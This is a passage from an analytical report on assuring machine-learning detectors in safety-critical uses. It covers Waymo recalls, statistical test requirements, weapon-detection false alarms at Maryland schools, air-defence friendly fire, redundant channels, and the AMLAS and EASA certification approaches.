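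An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first to stop for a bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented this. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus illegally, and there were no crashes.

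On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the December recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents identified in its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

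Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not remove every cause, but it may still have helped. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year has passed since, so most of the incidents could fall in the later period even if violations had become much rarer. Waymo's reply is also hard to evaluate, because schools close in the summer and a car can break the law without getting a citation.

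Neither side's figures include the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which is needed to calculate a violation rate. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle. If 3,000 independent encounters had produced no violations, for example, the rule of three would support a claim, with about 95% confidence, of fewer than one violation per 1,000 encounters.

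### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo's next recall also involved a correct detection followed by a wrong response. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but did not stop, and the water was too deep. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, covers 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

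A software update did not solve the problem on freeways for long. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June.

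The new software had more incidents in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department explained that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states too.

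| Recall report | Vehicles | What the cars did | Failure that Waymo identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Decision after noticing the bus |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove on towards flood water | Decision after detecting the water |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both |

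The first row comes from NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, which reports at least seven low-speed crashes and no injuries. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. One covers closed freeway lanes and still has no final remedy. The other followed a collision and covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

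Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the first Atlanta incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). It may well have been rare per mile, but at two million miles a week, a failure that occurs once in a million miles happens about twice a week.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians, according to NPR. Rivers mentions a more recent company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. NPR adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the conclusion that the cars are safer. The two analyses are not fully independent, because the newsletter's author, Timothy B. Lee, has also written about Waymo for Ars Technica.

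The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company also put more cars on the road. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Waymo staff wrote that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not independent either, though liability claims are harder for a company to leave out than crash reports.

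All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Injuries are common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Deaths are much rarer. At two million miles a week, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would average one death about every 46 weeks.

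The crash record also covers more than one software release. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about two months, long enough to cover some 15 million miles. If no deaths occurred in those miles, the rule of three would show only that this release caused fewer than 20 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 18 times the human rate. Relying on the whole record means assuming that each new release is roughly as safe as the previous ones, but the release with the school-bus defect was worse in one respect.

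A good crash record is compatible with all the recalls. None of the school-bus violations that Waymo linked to the August release caused a collision, so crash statistics don't include them. They still put children in danger, and more of them might have led to a collision. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The average crash rate is the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but it doesn't give a school district the rate it needs, which is violations per stopped bus.

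### Starting with more than ignorance

Assessors usually start with some knowledge of a system, perhaps that its developers followed a careful process or that a similar product has a good record. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

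For example, an assessor might be 90% sure before testing that a detector misses no more than one threat in 10,000, and want to be 95% sure that it misses no more than one in 1,000. The most pessimistic possibility is that a good detector misses exactly one in 10,000 and a bad one only just exceeds one in 1,000, because these two are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* threats without a miss, the odds that the detector meets the limit are

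(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The odds have to reach 19 to 1, or 95%, which takes about 830 threats instead of 3,000. An assessor who is 50% sure at the start needs about 3,300 threats, one who is 10% sure needs about 5,700, and one who is already 95% sure needs no test.

The saving is real if the assessor can justify the 90%. Conventional equipment may have a long record that supports such a figure, but the figure is harder to justify for a newly retrained network, which has no record of its own. The method also still assumes that the trials are independent and representative.

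### Simulation and scenario catalogues

A computer can run 1.2 million simulated trials overnight. This is an excellent way to find defects, because developers can investigate each simulated miss. But simulation can support a claimed miss rate only if it predicts what the real detector would do with a real threat. Testers can check this by running the same cases in simulation and in real trials. If 300 real trials reveal no miss that the simulation failed to predict, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of such misses, which is ten times the permitted miss rate of 0.1%. Reducing the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 real trials, as many as the original test. Simulation can reduce that number only if there are other reasons to trust it, for instance that its errors come from well-understood physics.

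Scenario testing uses real trials more efficiently. A car may have to drive thousands of miles before it meets a stopped school bus, but testers on a closed track can stage 300 encounters in a few days. They then multiply the failure rate in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs, and add up the results. This method assumes that the staged encounters resemble real ones, that the frequencies are right and that the catalogue of scenarios is complete. If 0.1% of real encounters fit no scenario, the system could fail in all of them, which alone would use up the permitted failure rate. To show that the catalogue misses less than 0.1% of real encounters, testers would need about 3,000 randomly chosen ones that all fit it.

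Waymo's four-hour session with seven buses had limits of this kind. It may have taught the company a good deal about lights and stop arms. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a spokesperson who mentions collecting data on light patterns with the district. But a parking lot probably did not reproduce the traffic that could lead a car's software to classify the car as being in the way, and a test of the car alone would not cover mistakes by a remote assistant.

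### Staged release

Developers can also accept that some defects will appear only in use, and release the system gradually, starting with a few vehicles or airports and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) analysed this approach in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* and found it sound in the right circumstances, although the result depends heavily on how confident the assessor was before the release.

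Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that, if nothing is known beforehand about a system's reliability, a fleet that has driven a million miles without a serious failure has a 10% chance of reaching ten million without one. Expanding in smaller steps does not change this probability, but it means that fewer vehicles are in service when the failure happens, so developers can withdraw or correct the system sooner. Staged release therefore assumes that the first failure will be tolerable. Waymo was able to pull back from freeways twice, in May and November 2026, before a construction worker was hurt.

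It also assumes that somebody notices the failure. A camera on a school bus can record a car that drives past, and Waymo's monitoring detected a violation on 22 September 2025. When a baggage scanner misses a knife, the passenger normally boards the plane and nobody learns of the miss. A year without a reported miss at ten airports is therefore very weak evidence for installing the scanner at a hundred, unless staff have regularly tested it with planted objects.

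## Human review and second sensors as safeguards

If testing can't find every critical defect, developers can accept that a detector will make mistakes and rely on a person or a second sensor to catch them. School districts and the companies that sell them weapon detectors often make this argument. The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* quotes a letter telling families in Montgomery County, Maryland, that VOLT AI, which searches camera footage for dangers, "does not make decisions or take action on its own" because trained staff review whatever it flags. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) also says that a person has to verify every alert because no system is completely accurate.

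The argument depends on four premises:

- The reviewer sees the case in which the detector made a mistake.
- The reviewer has enough time to judge it.
- The reviewer has information that the detector lacked, and so is unlikely to repeat its mistake.
- The reviewer can stop the response.

### A reviewer who sees only alarms

Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that scans video from schools' existing cameras for visible guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* explains that the software sends images of possible guns to human reviewers. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy. However, as in alarm-only baggage screening, reviewers can cancel false alarms but cannot catch guns that the software misses.

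Reviewing alarms can only raise the miss rate, because it cannot recover guns the software missed. Suppose the software finds 95% of visible guns and the reviewers confirm 95% of those alarms. The police then receive alarms for 90.25% of the guns (0.95 × 0.95), so the miss rate almost doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If the reviewers also cancel 98% of the false alarms, only one in 50 false alarms reaches the police, which may well justify the extra misses.

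On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killed another student and then shot himself. Omnilert's gun-detection system was running but raised no alarm. The company told Undark that the student had not drawn the gun in view of any camera with gun detection. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble After It Fails* quotes its chief executive, who denied that the software had failed to recognise the gun. A wounded student has sued, alleging that Omnilert knew or should have known about significant limitations and advertised "unparalleled reliability".

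The chief executive's defence may be correct for the ML component, but the system as a whole still missed a threat. A test on images of guns would not count this kind of miss, because it includes only guns that a camera captured. If cameras with gun detection capture 60% of drawn guns and the software detects 95% of those, the system misses 43%. The Maryland Center for School Safety reports that districts typically install the software on only some of a school's cameras.

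### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student with a bag of Doritos was waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for* reports that an Omnilert reviewer agreed with the software that an image showed a gun. The company blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it, and its spokesperson said that the image still looked like a gun to most people. The student, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Whoever is right about the image, the reviewer judged the same picture as the software and repeated its mistake. Futurism mentions that ZeroEyes mistook a middle-school student's clarinet for a weapon and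 the school went into lockdown. A reviewer probably repeated the software's mistake there too, because ZeroEyes has people validate images before it sends an alert. Undark reports a claim that ZeroEyes takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to sending officers.

The second review at Kenwood worked. The Banner gives the school system's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
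| 7:05 to 7:06 | School safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police arrive |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message and enlarged the picture, which the investigators noted can cause a user to overlook the message cancelling the alert. They said the principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking* reports another finding,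 that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software ignores race and responds to moving objects. This is weak evidence, because software can raise more false alarms for one group than another without using race as an input. Comparing false-alarm rates across groups would be a better test.

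Sending an alert to many people makes it less likely that a real threat will be ignored, but more likely that someone will act on a cancelled alert. The Maryland Center for School Safety says that several people receive each alert "for redundancy". Suppose 15 people receive an alert and act independently. If each has a 20% chance of ignoring a real alert, it is almost impossible that all of them will ignore it. But if each has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 26%. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format.

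Four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and others on 17 November 2026 (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). The complaint, summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*, alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, that three officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within two minutes, and that more than ten minutes later the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original image. Officers, many with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four students. The students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for*), but the inspector general's account suggests that the principal had not seen it. No court has ruled on the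 allegations.

Omnilert apologised to the students and said the case shows why human review matters and "why a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district's reviewers identified the error in time, but the fourth premise failed because the police response did not depend on their decision, and a screenshot of an alert does not change when the alert is cancelled.

### Thousands of alerts for each weapon

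Baltimore City, a separate school district, uses walk-through scanners from the company Evolv. Staff search a student's belongings after each alert, so they have better information than the scanner did and can stop the student at the door, but the number of alerts makes this difficult. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reports that the scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert. That is 4,200 alerts, or about 155 per school. At an assumed 20 seconds each, checking them would take about 52 minutes of staff time per school each morning.

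The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the report. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports that over 73,000 scans in an earlier six-school trial produced over 17,500 alerts and found ten weapons. The article puts the weapons at 1% of alerts, but its counts give about 0.06%, or one alert in 1,750.

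The scanners may deter students from bringing weapons, as a school official told the city council they seem to, but the counts of weapons found can't distinguish deterrence from missed weapons. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife past Evolv scanners in his backpack and, police say, later stabbed a classmate. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, cited the case in its action against Evolv, and a 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims.

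The Banner reports that Omnilert has produced thousands of alerts in Baltimore County since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% false positives, but a correct detection of an officer's own gun, for example, would not require a call either. Either way, the people who check these alerts almost never see a real threat.

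### What rarity and automated advice do to reviewers

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered displays for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in 100 did. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the test with 125 newly trained TSA officers, who searched simulated bags. The officers also missed a larger share of threats when 5% or less of the bags contained one than when half did.

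The officers did better after a short session with many threats and immediate feedback. This supports the screening companies' practice of inserting artificial weapons into real scans. The result does not apply exactly to Baltimore's school staff, who search real bags, but they have little reason to look beyond the laptop when a scanner almost always flags a laptop.

Automated advice can also make people less careful. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored a simulated aircraft's instruments, some with help from a computer that was usually right about when to act. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

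Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Airport screeners can make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct alarms. Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018) tested screeners at two international airports with an automated explosives detector. In one arrangement, the screeners could clear its alarms after looking at the image. In the other, every alarm sent the bag for further inspection. The second arrangement detected more explosives but produced slightly more false alarms. The first missed more explosives because screeners cleared some correct alarms, as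 expected from the 95% example.

Human review may still be useful, but these experiments show that an assessor can't take the reviewer's accuracy from a test in which half the cases are threats, or from a test without the detector. The trial has to test the person and the detector together, with threats about as rare as they will be in operation, and include enough detector errors to measure how often people catch those errors.

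### One minute to decide

In air defence, the reviewer may have a minute or less. The two examples here show how people review a machine's judgement under pressure. Both involve conventional systems that use identification rules written by engineers, so their errors are not ML failures.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched broadly drawn criteria. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

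A second channel should have prevented the Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado. Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them by answering a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's was probably not working. The battery also lacked some of the codes, and without its full communications equipment it could not use other units' information about the airspace. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

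The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If transponders had failed on 1% of those sorties, about 400 friendly flights would not have answered, so the lack of a reply was poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

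Human review isn't a sufficient safeguard if the reviewers have the same bad information as the machine and fear that waiting will kill them. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. The ship had recently been defending its carrier group against missiles and drones from Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired a missile at a second jet, but it missed. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. It also pointed to faulty identification equipment and too little training with the rest of the group.

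### The arithmetic of two channels

Engineers call each independent means of detection a channel, and two channels are much better than one only if they fail on different cases. The probability that both miss a threat is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

Suppose each channel misses 1% of threats and the system raises an alarm if either one does:

| Share of the first channel's misses that the second also misses | Threats that both miss |
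|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 1% |

In the second row, the second channel catches nine out of ten of the threats the first one misses, but the system still misses ten times as many threats as it would if the channels' errors were independent. A small group of difficult threats is enough to cause this. If one threat in 1,000 is a plastic weapon that neither channel can detect, the joint miss rate can't fall below 0.1%, however well the channels detect everything else. The extra channel also adds false alarms. If each channel has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%.

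Showing that two channels' errors are independent takes as much testing as measuring their joint miss rate directly. If the first channel misses about 1% of threats, a test with 3,000 threats yields about 30 misses. If the second channel catches all 30, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on its miss rate in such cases, which supports a joint miss rate of 0.1%. Supporting a rate of 0.01% takes about 300 first-channel misses and therefore 30,000 threats, as many as testing the pair directly would take.

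### Why separately built programs fail together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with conventional software. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The experimenters accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

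Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students had worked separately, but many of them found the same parts of the problem hard, and different mistakes could cause failures on the same unusual input.

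ML components can also fail together because developers often train them on the same public data and start from the same pretrained networks. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) found that different vision networks got remarkably similar sets of images wrong, even when their designs differed. The overlap between the networks' errors and people's errors was little greater than chance. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Although this result comes from language models rather than threat detectors, it is a reason not to count two networks as independent channels when one is used to check the other.

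The finding about people supports human review, provided that the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the network's answer. Once the reviewer has seen that answer, their errors are no longer independent of the network's, as the radiologists showed. A person can also introduce an error, as when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

A sensor that works on a different physical principle usually makes a better second channel than another network with the same input. A swab can find traces of explosive in a bag that looks harmless on an X-ray image, and a metal detector can respond to a gun hidden from cameras. Critics, including former Nashville school board member Fran Bush, argue that metal detectors would probably have found the gun at Antioch. Metal detectors also depend on staff and secure doors. In April 2024, a student in Dallas walked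 through his school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate, and the school police blamed "human error", according to Education Week (2026). The following year, a student opened a locked side door at the same school for a classmate, who then shot and wounded four people.

A second channel also has to be left on to work as a safeguard. Uber's test car in Tempe had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the NTSB. Its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest the car already had a useful safeguard.

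### Rules that limit what a learned component can cause

Another kind of safeguard checks what the system is about to do instead of trying to recognise the threat again. The check uses a rule simple enough for conventional assurance. Lui Sha described a widely used version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a monitor switches control to a simpler, well-tested controller before the system reaches a state from which the simpler one could not recover.

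For a car, the rule might be that it must always be able to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors have found clear. At speed *v*, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance in metres is

0.5*v* + *v*<sup>2</sup> / 12.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 43 metres. If fog reduces the clear distance to 30 metres, the monitor has to slow the car to about 16 metres per second (58 km/h), whatever the learned component recommends. Engineers can state this rule precisely, test the code that applies it and perhaps prove that code correct. They don't need to define a pedestrian, because any solid object shortens the clear distance. But the rule depends on measuring that distance accurately, and a sensor that detects solid objects may miss flood water or a hole in the road.

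Such rules work better against false alarms than against misses. A rule can block an action, such as firing a weapon into an area reserved for friendly aircraft. When a scanner misses a gun, there is no action to block, and the only remedy is a cautious default, such as opening a random share of all bags. If staff open 5% of the bags that raise no alarm and find every threat in them, they cut the miss rate by only a twentieth.

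The rule also has to apply at the last step before harm. In Baltimore County, Omnilert could have programmed its app to refuse to forward a cancelled alert, but that would not have stopped someone from sending a screenshot. A stronger rule would require the police dispatcher to check the alert's current status before sending armed officers. That rule would need an exception for callers who report seeing a gun themselves, and people could use the exception to get around it.

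### When no response is safe

A monitor needs a safe fallback. At an airport, staff can hold a suspicious bag and clear the area, which is expensive but protects people whether or not the bag contains a bomb. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, and even a cautious manoeuvre can do harm. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. This fallback relied on correct perception, and an engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

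Sending armed police to a school over a possible gun exposes students to danger if the alert is false, even though it may seem cautious. Weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff moved students elsewhere during the search, and nobody reported drawn guns. Locking doors and checking the live cameras first would be safer if the alert is false, but it would delay police if the gun is real, and the Antioch gunman fired all his shots within 17 seconds.

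An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback needs working sensors and a second controller to keep it flying. Air defence may have no safe fallback, because a Patriot crew that fires may kill friendly aircrew, and one that waits may let a missile hit the people it is defending. Commanders can reduce the danger beforehand by keeping friendly aircraft out of certain areas or by allowing automatic fire only during a missile attack. The outcome then depends on identifying the object correctly in the minute left to decide.

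## What certifiers accept as evidence in transport and defence

Someone has to decide whether a detector may enter service even though it will miss some threats, and human reviewers and second sensors will catch only some of those. An authority decides for aircraft and airport scanners before they enter service. In the United States, carmakers certify their own products, and armed forces mostly test and approve their own weapons. All of them look at test results and records of how the developers worked, but in very different proportions.

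### AMLAS, a safety case in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component during its development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a hypothetical detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

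Safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will encounter, how many camera frames will show each sign, and the car's braking distance. In the example, the detector must therefore find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

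Each stage of AMLAS then adds a claim and its evidence. Together they make a short safety argument for the detector:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector meets the safety requirements that apply to it in the stated environment | The analysis that produced the three requirements |
| 2. Requirements (weakest link) | The targets given to the ML developers are a valid translation of those requirements | Expert review or simulation in support of the target "mean average precision of at least 0.90" |
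| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts of images by rain, fog, glare and other conditions, and checks of the labels |
| 4. Learning | The developers trained a suitable network, and it meets the targets on their own test data | A log of their decisions, and the test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets the targets on data the developers have not used | Independent tests, with formal proofs where possible |
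| 6. Deployment | The network still meets the requirements inside the car | Repeated tests on the car's own computer, and monitoring in use |

The second stage is the weakest because average precision combines detection and false alarms over all thresholds. A detector that finds 92% of stop signs without any false alarms, but can't find the other 8% at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.92. That beats the target of 0.90, but the detector fails the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. It would still pass an independent test against the target alone. Measuring the three original requirements directly as well would fix this. When Paterson and colleagues choose between finished networks, they compare misses and false alarms directly, but not position errors.

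Even under the original requirements, other software in the car has to filter out false alarms, because a rate of 1% per frame at ten frames a second allows a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. The 95% figure, like Pai's target for single images, also needs a separate test of whole encounters.

The third stage depends on a list of conditions that experts draw up. The example has six, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four settings each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. The images in the example come from Germany although the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes the irrelevant signs. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones. AMLAS requires the team to record and justify these choices, which a reviewer can then dispute, but it provides no way to identify conditions the team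 has forgotten.

For the fifth stage, the independent testers deliberately collect difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find faults, but the miss rate measured on these cases does not estimate the miss rate on ordinary roads. AMLAS also does not specify how many independent cases are enough.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. After a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, staff monitoring it found that the software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis, which the first stage of AMLAS assumes is complete, had missed this hazard. Paterson and colleagues say they don't yet know how to define precise safety metrics for ML, justify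 data requirements on safety grounds, or keep the evidence valid over a system's life. A safety case built with AMLAS therefore gives a reviewer a well-organised argument, but the reviewer still has to judge its hardest steps.

### Learning assurance in civil aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a similar sequence, which it calls learning assurance. It replaces the parts of the DO-178C route that fail for a trained network. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps in a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean:

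1. Derive the ML component's requirements from those of the whole system.
2. Collect, label and divide the data to match the requirements.
3. Choose the measures of performance, the candidate types of network and the training software.
4. Train the candidates and select one.
5. Evaluate the selected network on the test data and study its failures.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check that the converted network is still accurate and runs fast enough.
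8. Have independent reviewers check that the developers used the right data correctly throughout, then verify the requirements.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because developers train and test the network on one computer, then convert it for another and test it again. The second round of tests matters because a certified computer may need a compressed version of the network, with less precise weights, whose outputs can differ from those of the version that passed the first tests.

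How much evidence EASA wants depends partly on the role of the person using the system. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

| Level | What the AI-based system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, without direct users or a link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person who is gathering information, analysing it or deciding |
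| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

The level is separate from the severity of a failure, which engineers still grade through a hazard analysis.

### The Daedalean traffic detector

Cima and colleagues applied these ideas to a camera system that detects other aircraft, including those without a transponder. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into 512-by-512-pixel squares. A neural network draws a box around each aircraft it finds and labels it with a type and a confidence score. Conventional tracking software then links the boxes across successive images and discards isolated ones. Daedalean limited the ML component to single images because engineers can assure the rest of the system by established methods.

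The study considers two uses. In one, the system advises a pilot. In the other, it feeds a flight computer on a fully autonomous aircraft. The network could be the same, but the consequences of losing it are not:

| Situation when detection fails | Advising a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Fault reported, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
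| Fault not reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Fault not reported, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The advisory system's milder ratings rest on a written assumption that pilots will stay as alert to other traffic as they were without it. That is doubtful, because the students in the flight-monitoring experiment by Skitka and colleagues were far less watchful when they had a usually reliable computer. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so an applicant should have to test this assumption with pilots.

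The statistical core of learning assurance is a guarantee of the form

average error on new data < average error in development + margin,

where the margin shrinks as the amount of data grows. It holds only if the new data come from the conditions the developers specified, so Cima and colleagues treat a monitor for unfamiliar input as essential. They also point out that an average can hide poor performance in part of the operating domain. A helicopter against a dark background is harder to see, and one picture in the study shows a helicopter that occupies a single pixel. Where a detector is weak, its errors tend to come in runs, and tracking software that assumes unrelated errors will handle them badly. The study therefore wants developers to check averages within separate regions of the domain, and to look for systematic mistakes, such as traffic cones that the network consistently took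 for helicopters.

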